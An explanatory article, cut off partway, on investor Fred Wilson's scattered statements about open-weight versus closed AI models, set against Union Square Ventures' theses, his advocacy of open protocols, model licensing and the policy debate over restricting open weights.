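# Fred Wilson on open and closed AI models

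## Who is Fred Wilson, and what makes an AI model open or closed?

Fred Wilson is an American venture capitalist, a co-founder of the New York firm Union Square Ventures (USV) and the author of AVC, a long-running blog about technology and investing. The AI industry is divided over whether people will build on AI models that anyone can download and run, or on models that a few companies keep on their own computers and rent out. Wilson has commented publicly on this question only a few times, and briefly. USV has written about AI at much greater length.

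Wilson has worked in venture capital since 1987. According to his official biography, Union Square Ventures' *Fred Wilson*, he holds an engineering degree from MIT and an MBA from Wharton, and he founded an earlier firm, Flatiron Partners. He and Brad Burnham started Union Square Ventures (USV) in 2003. TIME (2013) called Wilson the most prominent technology investor in New York City. USV then held stakes in Twitter, Foursquare and the craft marketplace Etsy, and TIME estimated that it gained nearly $200 million when Yahoo bought the blogging service Tumblr for $1.1 billion. In the same year, USV led an early investment round in the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. That stake returned an estimated $4.6 billion, according to a newsletter article, Refining VC's *How USV Built Venture's Most Copied Content Machine*.

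Wilson's blog, AVC, is a large part of why people outside finance know his name. He started it in September 2003, when venture capitalists rarely explained themselves in public, and posted nearly every day for most of two decades. In a January 2024 entry in AVC's *Posts from VC & Technology*, he said he had written over 9,000 posts and asked whether AI companies owed him a share of their revenue for training on them. In May 2024 he announced that he no longer planned to post on the original site and would write on a blockchain-based publishing service he already used.

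### USV and its theses

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors and buys stakes in young companies. Union Square Ventures (USV) keeps its funds small for the industry. It reports raising $125 million for its first in 2004 and $275 million for one in 2022. It also invests by a published thesis. As Wilson explained in AVC's *USV Thesis 3.0* (2018), the partners state concisely what they want to fund and, by implication, what they will turn down. The 2003 thesis was to invest in the internet's application layer, meaning the products people use rather than the cables, servers and software underneath. By 2007 the partners had narrowed that to networks with fast-growing numbers of users. The 2018 version favored "trusted brands" that broaden access to knowledge, capital and well-being, and the current one favors the edges of large markets under technological and social pressure.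 USV has since written theses about AI as well.

A thesis of this sort is partly a forecast and partly a description of investments already made. Wilson acknowledged in 2018 that USV had been investing according to its new thesis before announcing it. When a reader asked which came first, the portfolio or the thesis, he compared it to the chicken and the egg. So when USV publishes a view about where a technology is heading, it may already own shares in companies that would gain if the view proved right.

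### What a user can do with each kind of model

A modern AI model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary software can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. A customer's program sends a request over the internet to computers run by the developer or an approved cloud company, which run the model and send back the answer. The customer usually pays by the amount of text processed. Anything confidential in the request has to leave the customer's machines, so its privacy depends on a contract. The customer can change the instructions in each request and any settings the developer offers, but the developer can withdraw a setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed three controls over how its Claude models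 choose words when it released the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

Customers can switch hosts only within limits that the developer sets. They can get Claude through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no other company can offer it without Anthropic's agreement. The developer also decides when access ends. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. It gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and retired it on November 30, so businesses that had built products around the model had two months to test and adopt another. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can no longer continue studying models once they are retired. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again.

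Governments can also cut off access, with far less warning. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company suspended the models for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned about two weeks later.

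Users can download an open-weight model's weights and run them on their own computer or a rented one, so their prompts and documents need never reach the developer. The hardware can be modest if the user accepts a weaker model. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compares models by the equipment they need. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a general capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Smaller models run on phones, and farmers in East Africa use one to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal.

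A user who has the weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the user's own examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of a trade or change what it will refuse to do. Any company with suitable hardware can run the same files, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices can move the model to another. If the developer abandons the model or goes bankrupt, the downloaded copy still works.

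The license may still restrict what the user does with that copy. Toscano (2025) gave several examples in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Alibaba's license for Qwen limited use in products with more than 100 million active users, and Meta's license for Llama 4 barred use in the European Union. The licenses for DeepSeek and Grok referred to separate acceptable-use rules that the developers could change later.

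Developers who run a model themselves also take on work that a closed supplier would do. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames the tools for deploying open models. Of the developers asked about obstacles, 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure, and only 17% said the models performed too poorly.

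A fully open-source release adds the training code, and the training data or a detailed account of it, to the weights. Someone with only the weights can observe that a model favors one answer over another, but has no direct way to trace that pattern to its source or check whether test questions were in the training data. Someone with the full materials can investigate both, and can also remove some of the data, retrain the model from scratch and publish the result. A Swiss public consortium released a national model this way, with its weights, data and training code. It trained the model on public supercomputers that few users could match, so for most people the practical gain over open weights is the chance to inspect the model.

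### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. Under the terms set by the Open Source Initiative, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Legal permission is not enough. The developer must also supply what an engineer would need to modify the system properly:

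- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last requirement does not oblige developers to release data they cannot lawfully share. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) explains in the questions and answers accompanying *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that a developer who trained on medical records, for example, must describe them in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a similar collection from its own patients. Some critics argue that a system is reproducible and secure only if its data is fully accessible. OSI replies that requiring full access would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

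Most models that people call open fail even this more lenient test, usually because the developer does not disclose the data. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information OSI asks for. Others fail because of licenses like those Toscano described. When volunteers tested the definition in 2024, the models that passed included Pythia and OLMo, both from nonprofit research groups, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Half of the ten most-used open models carry a license that OSI has approved for software, but OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cautions that this does not mean they meet the AI definition.

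OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) found that OSI's definition "did not gain support" and that people increasingly speak of "open weight" models instead. Everyday use of "open source" remains loose. Wilson wrote about "open-source AI models" in January 2024, nine months before OSI's definition existed, so he cannot have had its requirements in mind. He more likely meant models with downloadable weights. USV also praises "open source models" on its website, but that passage is about ways of building a company, not AI models.

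### Why openness matters to people

Supporters of openness expect it to limit any one supplier's power. If many companies can host and adapt the same model, its developer can less easily raise prices or shut out a rival, and a start-up can build a product without first paying to train a model. The Open Source Initiative says the benefits of open-source AI include competition and less "monoculture", in which everyone depends on the same few systems.

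People concerned with safety worry about open models because anyone with the skill can train away the safeguards once the weights are public, and no company or government can recall the copies. The developer of a closed model can block a user who is planning a cyberattack, add a filter or withdraw the model. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington considered restrictions on open-weight models. OSI's executive director, O'Brien (2026), opposed them in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, arguing that Americans would lose the ability to study and secure models that the rest of the world went on using.

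### Evidence of Wilson's view

The strongest evidence of what Wilson thinks is a signed post on AVC, because he chose the words and the occasion, and the date is known. His posts appeared on AVC.com for most of his career, on a blockchain-based site called Mirror from 2021 to 2023, and on AVC.xyz since then. His replies to readers beneath the older posts are also his own words, though he wrote them quickly. Dates matter because Wilson changes his mind in public. Refining VC describes how he wrote about Bitcoin as money to spend in 2014 but was explaining by 2017 why he no longer spent it.

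Recorded conversations also give Wilson's own words, but he is speaking without preparation and answering other people's questions. His agreement with a host's suggestion is weaker evidence of his views than a claim he volunteers. When a partner also speaks, a listener has to keep track of who said what. Many of these recordings are mostly about the past. The interview *204. Fred Wilson, Of Union Square Ventures*, for example, covers his investments in GeoCities, Etsy, Coinbase and MongoDB.

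Posts by Union Square Ventures or its other partners are evidence of what Wilson's colleagues think, and he may disagree with any of them. The partners keep personal blogs, and the firm's site names the author of each post. In the firm's *Obliterate, Don't Automate*, another partner takes up a short post that Wilson wrote in 2015, on backing companies that replace a market instead of automating it, and extends the idea to AI, so only the original idea can be attributed to Wilson. A partner's argument is better evidence of Wilson's views when he endorses it under his own name. In AVC's *I've Moved Onchain* (2024), for example, he praised his partner Nick Grossman's account of why developers should be able to build on one another's services. That endorsement doesn't extend to Grossman's other writing.

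## What has Wilson himself said about open models and dominant AI companies?

Wilson's clearest written statement about open AI models is a single sentence in "What Will Happen In 2024", a forecast he published on AVC on New Year's Day 2024. Roberts (2024), writing in Fortune that week, described AI as the essay's main focus, but Wilson wrote more about AI applications, lawsuits and regulation than about the models themselves.

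Wilson began with what he called the AI "stack", layers of technology that each build on the one below. He put large language models at the bottom, with models for audio, images and video. Companies ran these in the cloud and let other developers build on them through programming interfaces. He then wrote that the emergence of "very good open-source AI models" was "possibly even more important", and that they "in many cases can outperform the closed-source models".

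Because developers now had good models to build on, Wilson expected 2024 to bring products designed around AI from the start, and public attention to shift from the model companies to those products. He compared the moment to the arrival of the browser and the iPhone, which led to waves of websites and mobile apps. He expected older software companies to add AI to keep up.

In these remarks, Wilson did not complain about closed models, and he called their interfaces well documented and well supported. When he named the models that had held everyone's attention in 2023, he listed Meta's open-weight Llama beside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without remarking on the difference. He also did not explain "even more important". He could have been thinking of price, independence from a single supplier or the freedom to modify a model, and each would lead to a somewhat different position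 today.

### Did open models outperform closed ones in January 2024?

The best closed models were clearly ahead at the time. Chatbot Arena, a widely followed ranking, was based on people's choices between two anonymous answers to the same question. In an early 2024 letter, *What If Large Language Models Become a Commodity?*, the online education company DeepLearning.AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 was first in the ranking and Google's Bard had just jumped to third. Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, was roughly level with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, in eleventh place. The investment firm Radical Ventures also cited GPT-4 as a leading closed model, and predicted that the most advanced closed models would stay ahead of the most advanced open ones by "a meaningful margin" through 2024.

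Wilson was wrong if he meant that open models were beating the strongest closed ones. A weaker reading of his claim holds up better, because by January 2024 a company could download a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT that had brought AI wide attention a year earlier. His phrase "in many cases" could also cover narrow tasks, where a small model fine-tuned on the right examples can beat a larger general one. Chatbot Arena measured only which written answers people preferred, whereas Wilson had just mentioned audio, images and video. He named no model, task or test, so it is hard to say more exactly what he got right.

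Other people in the field were similarly optimistic about the supply of models. The DeepLearning.AI letter described many small teams that seemed able to train their own large models, and forecast many new entrants that year. If that made models a commodity, available from several sellers at similar quality, more of the profit would go to whoever built the best products with them, which is close to the future Wilson described. Open models have since come much nearer to the frontier, and in September 2026 Mozilla put their lag at about four months, but this doesn't make his sentence accurate for the month he wrote it.

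### Empire AI

Wilson objected to concentration more directly in another January 2024 post, about university research. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, had told him the previous summer that universities lacked the AI computing equipment that the top technology companies had. Secunda wanted a shared center in upstate New York, and he persuaded Wilson to support it, and then the philanthropist Jim Simons, the state's leading universities and its governor, Kathy Hochul.

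According to AVC's *Empire AI*, the project had commitments of more than $400 million over ten years, with $275 million from the state and the rest from universities and donors. Wilson supported it because "cutting-edge AI/ML research should not be limited to large tech companies." He wanted universities to be on "equal footing" and hoped other states would copy the plan. He also had a local motive, since he has promoted New York's technology industry for years, and he praised the state government for investing in it.

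The post is about access to computing, not the release of model weights. A university with its own processors could train models, but Wilson did not ask OpenAI or Google to release their models or propose that researchers who used the center be required to publish what they trained there. Someone could support everything in the post and still think that the most capable models should stay closed.

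Spread evenly over the years, Empire AI's funding comes to about $40 million a year for all the participating institutions. In his New Year's essay, Wilson had put OpenAI's 2023 revenue at over $1.5 billion. Revenue is not the same as spending on computers, but the gap is wide enough that Empire AI could help academics do more research without putting them on an "equal footing" with a leading company.

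### Apple and Google against ChatGPT

In December 2023, Wilson called leaving ChatGPT out of his forecast for that year "a big miss". He thought that a technology reaches the mainstream only when a consumer product lets everyone see its power firsthand, and that ChatGPT had done this for AI, as the Netscape browser had for the web.

A year later he predicted that Apple and Google would take over that role. *Gazing Into the Crystal Ball* (Newcomer and Renbarger, 2025) reports that his list for 2025 had the two companies using their existing market power to pass ChatGPT in consumer AI prompts, the requests users give to a model, by the end of the year. Apple and Google supply the software on nearly all smartphones, so either can put an assistant in front of people who haven't looked for one. If Wilson was right, control over phones and search would matter more than starting first.

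In this prediction about who would dominate, Wilson gave no hint of whether he welcomed the result. The prediction has little to do with openness, since the main assistants involved were closed products. But it suggests he didn't expect good open models to stop a few large companies from controlling how most people reach AI.

It is unclear how seriously he meant the prediction. Newcomer and Renbarger credited him with a record of seeing into the future, but were unsure how many of his predictions to take at face value. In the same list, he predicted that an air taxi service would compete with the L train in New York and that a Dyson housekeeping robot called Judy would sell in the millions. He also made a more sober forecast that the driverless taxi company Waymo would pass Uber in rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

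There is no good evidence that the ChatGPT prediction came true. Apple, Google and OpenAI do not publish comparable counts of consumer prompts, and the result would depend on what counted as a prompt. Including every Google search that produces an AI-written answer would greatly increase Google's total, while counting only chatbot conversations would favor OpenAI. In Newcomer's *2026 Predictions* (2026), a podcast recorded just after the deadline, one speaker expected OpenAI to have a difficult year because of growing competition, but the group agreed that it still had a huge consumer business and did not suggest that it had already lost its lead.

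### Posts and podcasts in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models and alarmed investors in American technology shares. R1 supported Wilson's claim about open models much better than anything available when he made it. He is not known for any public reaction to it, although he may well have commented in conversation or in a short post that few people noticed.

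In an early 2025 AVC post, "Drinking From A Firehose", Wilson agreed with fellow investor Yoni Rechtman that oversized venture funds push companies to take and waste too much money, even as AI makes companies cheaper than ever to build. Wilson said that investors offered every breakout company in USV's portfolio ten times what it needed, and he hoped that more founders would refuse and grow on their own revenue. The lower cost of building a company fits his 2024 view that AI helps small companies build products, but he did not say whether the savings came from open or closed models.

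Wilson wrote in *USV's Slow Hunch* that he avoids podcasts "like the plague", which is one reason there are so few recordings of him talking about AI. He made an exception in March 2025, when his partner Nick Grossman interviewed him and Brad Burnham together for 75 minutes. Wilson told his readers that the second half had a lot about AI and crypto. In *The Slow Hunch Podcast*, Grossman listed a segment of nearly four minutes as "The risk of market consolidation in AI", and a later one of about ten minutes on AI's impact. The partners were therefore discussing the danger of a few dominant AI companies more than a year before open weights became a political fight in Washington. But Grossman's title for the segment doesn't establish whether Wilson, one of three speakers, raised the risk, shared the worry or thought it exaggerated.

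The published takeaways from Wilson's October 2025 interview on the Internet History Podcast list four technological revolutions happening at once: AI, synthetic biology, the energy transition and crypto. They do not mention open models. Wilson also wrote at length about energy and crypto in his 2024 essay. AI is one of several subjects he follows, and the choice between open and closed models is a small part of what he has said about it.

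### The 2026 predictions

The Wilson predictions for 2026 that journalists picked out add little on open models. *Famed Coinbase backer Fred Wilson predicts 2026 UX pivot for crypto* (2026) reported that he expected blockchains to "disappear behind better consumer interfaces". The hosts of the Newcomer podcast chose three more: smart glasses would finally find a real market, a record share sale by SpaceX would mark the top of the stock market, and an AI-generated song would get a Grammy nomination for song of the year.

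Wilson's prediction about glasses is indirectly relevant to dominant companies. He said the winning approach would not come from Meta, and one host objected that Meta was the only company in the business with any real scale. Wilson had bet on the market power of Apple and Google a year earlier, but here he bet against a company with a similar advantage, so he does not seem to believe that the largest company always wins.

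Newcomer and his co-hosts liked how specific the predictions were, but called them sometimes self-interested and partly "wish casting", or predicting what one hopes will happen. The same caution applies to all of Wilson's annual lists and to USV's theses.

### The "AI kill zone"

Wilson's longest public conversation about these subjects is a podcast with Michael Mignano, another USV partner, which the firm released on April 29, 2026. USV's description of *Fred Wilson on 40 Years in Venture* (2026) refers to "Fred's concerns about the AI kill zone".

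The kill zone is the range of businesses that AI developers may wipe out. Investors earlier used the phrase for markets so close to Google, Facebook or Amazon that a start-up could expect one of them to copy or buy it. In AI, the danger can come from a start-up's own supplier. If a small company rents a closed model and sells a tool that reviews contracts, the model's developer can add contract review to a product its customers already pay for, without buying model access from anyone. Each improvement in the general model may also make the specialized tool less necessary.

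USV titled the segment "AI Kill Zone: Legal AI is Dead, Energy Investments". Software for lawyers was evidently an example of a business at risk. Energy may have come up as a safer investment, since an AI company cannot replace a power plant with software, but this is a guess based on the title. "Legal AI is Dead" is USV's wording and may be blunter than anything Wilson said.

Open models would solve only part of this problem. The start-up would no longer depend on a competitor for its most important component, but the large developer could still enter the same market with a better model and many more customers. Someone worried about the kill zone could therefore favor open models, or stop investing in products that a model company might copy. The mention of energy is at least consistent with the second response.

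The conversation covered investing in decentralized AI, then open-source AI, for a little under two minutes each, just before turning to the kill zone. In its episode description, USV does not attribute a position on either topic to Wilson. The episode notes link to the firm's essay "Four Futures", in which USV counts a market as open even if all the models are closed, as long as many similar models compete.

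Wilson and Mignano discussed safety even more briefly. The section headed "Claude Mythos and Doomerism" lasted about a minute. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model that month because of its hacking ability, and "doomerism" is a mostly dismissive word for the belief that AI will end in catastrophe. Later they spent just over a minute on what scares Wilson about AI, then twice as long on the public backlash against it. The headings are too short to show whether Wilson fears powerful models or thinks the fear is overdone.

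Another segment covers building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, with Claude Code and Tasklet. USV says its agents are starting to replace its own partners. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Anthropic's closed models, so whatever Wilson thinks about openness, his firm uses closed models in its own work.

### Legal limits on open weights

The dispute over open weights in the summer of 2026 gave venture capitalists a strong reason to speak up. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of the year. The technology industry's sudden enthusiasm for open models threatened the easy returns investors expected from those two companies, but other investors stood to gain if start-ups could build on cheaper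 models.

In an interview that July, Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, defended open models against a growing push to restrict them, calling them critical for security, innovation and competition (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Wilson did not become a prominent voice on either side, and he has made no well-known statement on whether governments should limit the release of weights.

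His record on crypto suggests he would be wary of such limits. New York's financial regulator subpoenaed USV in 2014 over its crypto investments, and Wilson testified that respect for "the freedom to innovate" was what separated the United States from China. In 2023, the investors in USV's funds asked whether pressure from regulators would make the firm cut back. Wilson recounted on AVC that he told them, "When they want to shut it down, I say double down". He added that powerful technologies frighten the establishment, and that the thing to do is "invest in the cause of that fear".

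That was an argument about crypto, and he has been calmer about rules for AI. In the 2024 essay he predicted that years of litigation and regulation would eventually settle questions such as whether AI companies owe money to the writers whose work they train on. He did not object to this, and a few days later he praised a state government for funding AI research. All of these statements are consistent with opposing a ban on open weights, but also with accepting some narrower restriction on the most dangerous models.

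Wilson has given reasons for only two of his positions on AI. He argued that good models would bring a wave of applications, as the browser and the iPhone had, and that universities need computing power so that large companies are not the only ones doing advanced research. He gave no reasons for his claims that open models often outperform closed ones and that web3 will "help us trust AI". His two January 2024 posts do not address the safety objection that developers cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them.

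## How does the position follow from his views on open protocols?

By the time Wilson praised open-source AI models in January 2024, he had spent a decade arguing for open systems over ones that a single company controls, in email, social networks, app stores and money. He has not explained in detail how the argument applies to AI models, so the connection is partly inference, and some of it is weaker than it first looks.

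### Protocols and platforms

An open protocol is a published set of rules that anyone may write software to follow. In *The Golden Age Of Open Protocols* (AVC, 2016), Wilson cited TCP/IP, which carries data across the internet; HTTP, which the web uses; and SMTP, which email uses. Google could build Gmail on the email protocols without anyone's permission, and Gmail users can write to people who have never used a Google product. Wilson wrote that proprietary protocols tend to lock in users and drive value to owners such as Microsoft, Apple and Google.

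Wilson's example of a missed chance was Twitter, one of USV's investments. Outside developers had supplied things the early service lacked, including a search engine and an iPhone app, and then had to compete with Twitter or sell to it. Wilson thought they would not have faced that choice if Twitter had "imagined itself as a protocol". He didn't blame the founders, since nobody then knew how to make money from a protocol, and he had supported their approach.

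By 2016 he believed blockchains had solved the money problem. The creators of a protocol could issue digital tokens, keep some, and profit if the protocol caught on. USV's *Fat Protocols* soon developed this idea further. A reader, Matt Zagaja, objected that a token has value only if people need it to use some part of the system, and that this requirement would bring back the gatekeeping the internet had removed.

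Wilson was already worried about powerful platforms in 2014, when he wrote AVC's *Platform Monopolies*. He described how the internet cuts out middlemen: a knitter who got $10 from a boutique for a $25 hat could keep about $23 by selling it on Etsy. But people join the networks that other people already use, so the largest tend to become monopolies, and he wrote that the internet had "simply replaced the old boss with a new boss". He admitted that this was a strange thing for him to write, because USV's strategy was to invest in such networks. In AVC's *The End Of The Level Playing Field* (2017), he recalled entrepreneurs begging cable companies to carry their channels, and feared that start-ups would soon be begging Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. He told a reader that "we need the next big disruptive technology to show up".

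In AVC's *Open Up Vs Break Up* (2019), Wilson proposed forcing these companies to let others build on their services, rather than having governments break them up. People could then use Facebook through many competing apps, and rivals could build their own search products on Google's index. USV already owned part of DuckDuckGo, a search company that worked roughly this way. One reader complained that Wilson wanted less regulation for his own businesses and more for other people's. The following year he backed the game company Epic in its fight with Apple over app-store fees, and 9to5Mac's *Tech investor Fred Wilson says Apple and Google monopolies on app sales* (2020) quoted him as strongly opposed to Apple's and Google's monopolies over mobile apps.

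Wilson was asking Google for access to its search engine, not for the code. The equivalent in AI might be a rule that developers of closed models must serve every customer on fair and stable terms. Someone could accept his whole argument about platforms without asking any company to release its weights.

He has also argued the platform owner's side. In AVC's *The Twitter Platform's Inflection Point*, from April 2010, he told developers that the time for "filling the holes" in Twitter had "come and gone". He compared them to a company that had sold hard drives for the first Macintosh until Apple improved the computer, and urged them to build something entirely new. The AI "kill zone" that worried him in 2026 was a similar danger, but in 2010 he had a stake in the company that posed it. Later, in AVC's *Does Open Conflict With Making Money?*, he called Twitter's early openness unsustainable.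 He praised Etsy for opening up slowly while protecting the essentials of its business, advice an AI company could cite to defend keeping its weights private.

### Control of the database

In defending web3, Wilson argued in AVC's *Why Web3?* that "enormous market power accrues" to whoever controls the database behind a product. He took the argument from Albert Wenger, another USV partner, who had written in *Web3/Crypto*, on his blog Continuations, that letting anyone publish online was not enough while a few companies decided who could read and write to their databases. A public blockchain is a database that many computers maintain together, so no single owner can shut people out. The weights of a closed model pose a fairly similar problem to the one Wenger described, because the developer alone decides who may use them and for how long.

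Wilson applied this to his own writing when he left AVC.com in 2024. In his post announcing the move, in AVC's *Posts from crypto*, he complained that the old site kept his work in a closed database, that other developers could not build on it, and that neither he nor his readers had an identity they could take elsewhere. His new service, Paragraph, stores posts on Arweave, a blockchain for permanent storage, where anyone can read them regardless of which publishing service he uses. He wrote that his posts would survive even if he stopped paying his hosting bill.

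In the same announcement, Wilson wrote that Mirror, the service he had used until 2023, had merged with Paragraph and that its team was leaving to work on another app. A writer whose posts existed only on Mirror's computers would have had to rely on the new owner to keep them. Wilson disclosed that USV had invested in both services and in the team's next app, so he was promoting his firm's investments as well as describing his own habits.

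Wilson also distrusts governments that control access. He testified to New York's financial regulator in 2014, when his firm, Union Square Ventures, was investing in bitcoin companies, and published an account of his testimony the next day. At the hearing, he suggested that backing every internet service China blocked would have been a fantastic investment strategy, because China blocked the important ones. But he also said he had no problem with regulation "per se", and that "how and when it happens matters a lot".

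In AVC's *The Freedom To Innovate* (2023), Wilson advises putting money into whatever the establishment fears. This may be a good way to find investments, since established companies fear whatever threatens their business. But it doesn't help anyone judge whether a fear is justified, and some of the people building AI are among those most afraid of it.

### "Two sides of the same coin"

Wilson paired AI with web3 in his AVC post *Sign Everything* in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. He was certain that an AI could already make a video of him saying something he would never say. He proposed that people sign whatever they publish, using the cryptographic keys in their web3 wallets.

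A wallet holds a secret key and a matching public address. Software combines the key with the contents of a post to produce a signature, which anyone can check against the address. If someone changes a single letter of the post, the check fails. Readers who know which address belongs to Wilson can therefore tell his posts from imitations. He also valued storing the signed posts on Arweave, where they did not depend on one company.

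Wilson could validly sign an essay that ChatGPT had written, so his signature would not prove that he wrote it. A missing signature does not show that a video is fake, because most honest people sign nothing. Signatures also do not require a blockchain, which mainly adds a public, dated record that is hard to alter.

When Wilson used the phrase again on AVC in January 2024, he added that web3 would "help us trust AI", but this time he did not say how. It could do so in several ways. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights on a blockchain, so that customers could check whether a host was running the version they had paid for. Cryptographers have devised ways to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, though these add a great deal of computing. Rebecca Kaden, another USV partner, suggested in a USV post that people keep their own data on decentralized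 systems and choose which AI agents may use it, so that an AI travel agent could consult their restaurant preferences and old photos.

Wilson named only signing, permanent storage and, more loosely, tools to manage "our identity and our humanity". These all deal with where something came from or who controls it. A patient could confirm which model had given a piece of medical advice and still not know whether to follow it.

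### Is a model like a protocol?

In one important way it is: anyone can copy an open protocol or an open-weight model and build on it.

Models cost far more to develop than protocols, though. A few engineers can write a protocol, and it may last for decades, as SMTP has since 1982. The investor Vickery (2025), in *Open Source Generative AI*, put the budgets of the leading closed labs at over $10 billion. Their models also soon need replacing. Vickery was optimistic about open models, which typically caught up within six months, but somebody has to pay each time they do. USV has described the choice as between paid interfaces and "open source" models released by large technology companies. A start-up that takes the second option can keep using the model it has, but still depends on a large company for the next one.

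The crypto investment firm Variant calls this a "resource problem" in *Why (Good) AI Needs Crypto* (2025). Volunteers could build the Linux operating system by donating their time, but contributors to a large AI model would also have to donate computing power and data beyond any individual's means. Variant proposes paying them with a share of ownership. This is Wilson's 2016 plan for protocols, applied to something that costs far more to build, and USV has since backed Pluralis, a company trying something similar.

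Protocols also become more useful as more people use them, which is mostly not true of models. Every new email user makes email more useful to the others, which is why a private owner of email would be so powerful. If another million people download a model, it may attract better tools, but its answers to everyone else don't improve.

This difference weakens the case against closed models. Wilson feared monopoly because of network effects, since a developer who fell out with Twitter could not take its users elsewhere. A business that falls out with OpenAI can move to Anthropic or Google after some rewriting and testing, even though all three sell closed models. People could still become locked in to an assistant that holds years of their conversations and files. They would then need the data to be open, as Wilson argued in "Why Web3?", and publishing the weights would do little for them.

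His argument fits best where AI uses actual protocols. Agents need common rules for connecting to other software, and USV has praised the Model Context Protocol and similar standards as a way to keep AI applications as open as the early web. These standards work with closed models too. In *Intelligence wants to be free*, Catalini argues that open networks eventually win, but never in the form of the centralized product they challenge. Linux failed to replace Windows on the desktop and succeeded later in the cloud. If AI follows the same path, its open version may not look much like a free ChatGPT.

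### Software that nobody can turn off

Wilson came closest to applying his views on open protocols to AI in *Software That You Can't Shut Down*, published on his personal blog, AVC, in June 2023. He imagined an AI that teaches children to read better than humans can, which the authorities ban because they decide that only people should teach reading. If the AI ran on a fully decentralized blockchain, Wilson wrote, it would keep working for anyone with internet access as long as computers somewhere maintained the chain. He noted that governments had also tried to suppress alcohol, sex between people who love each other, and books about racism.

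Running a large model on a typical blockchain would be extremely slow and expensive, because many computers repeat every calculation. Open weights achieve most of what Wilson wanted without a blockchain, because a government can't switch off a model once thousands of people have copies, though it can punish them for using it.

Something like his story happened in June 2026, when a government order cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. The order could not have stopped people from using a model they already had on their own machines.

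People who worry about dangerous AI object that the developer of an open model can't cut off its users. If a closed model turns out to be very good at breaking into hospital computers, its developer can still cut off the attackers. A government that wrongly bans a reading tutor can lift the ban, as the United States did with alcohol, but nobody can undo the open release of a dangerous model.

Wilson's experience with crypto does not answer this. Looking back on 2022, when several large crypto companies failed, he wrote on AVC that he knew of no leading decentralized protocol that had blown up, and that their programs "did what they were programmed to do". His claim depends on what counts as leading and decentralized, since the Terra network had collapsed that May. Engineers write such programs line by line, and others can read them before trusting them with money. But an AI model's behavior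 emerges from training, and its developers may not learn what it can do until after they release it.

At least one of Wilson's partners, Albert Wenger, was worried at the time. He wrote a series of posts in 2023 about the risks of progress in AI, then another post called "Artificial Intelligence Existential Risk Dilemmas". Existential risks threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, and Wenger believed the dangers went beyond structural ones such as algorithmic bias. USV's website lists his post next to Wilson's praise of AIs that nobody can shut down.

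Defenders of open weights reply that secrecy is dangerous too. Outside researchers who have the weights can look for flaws and test the developer's claims, and companies can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Open-source software has benefited greatly from such scrutiny. People install a repaired program because it protects them, but someone using a model to attack others has no reason to switch to a safer version.

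Their other reply, which is closer to Wilson's own thinking, is about power. Horowitz and colleagues discussed what would happen if a few labs came to dominate AI. The public would have to trust those companies, and the governments that regulate them, not to abuse their position, and this situation might be as hard to reverse as a release of weights. That is a good reason to accept some misuse of open models. It is much less persuasive for a model that could help a small group kill large numbers of people, because the danger then comes from more people having that power.

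Wilson has not answered the safety objection. He did not mention dangerous AI in the 2023 post, and he is not known to have written about it since. He advises companies to open up slowly instead of starting wide open and closing later. This would suit a cautious developer, who could test a model for months before publishing it. But a developer that has released its weights cannot close up again if something goes wrong, the way Twitter could.

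## How does the position fit USV's investments, and does the market bear it out?

Wilson's partners have written at length about who will make money from AI if good models are plentiful and who will if they are scarce, a question he has only touched on. He did not sign these posts, but they fit his expectation that good models would bring a wave of new applications. Two colleagues, Andy Weissman and Grace Carney, wrote on USV's site that "Fred kicked off a conversation" about what AI's "native" applications would be. The firm's forecast has been half right so far. Open-weight models have become good, cheap and heavily used, but OpenAI and Anthropic still earn most of the revenue.

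### From "Fat Protocols" to "Four Futures"

Joel Monegro, then an analyst at the firm, published "Fat Protocols" on USV's site in 2016. He observed that the internet's shared protocols had created enormous value, but companies such as Google and Facebook had captured most of it by holding users' data. He called this thin protocols and fat applications, and he saw the reverse on blockchains. The Bitcoin network had a market value of about $10 billion, while the largest companies built on it were worth a few hundred million dollars at best.

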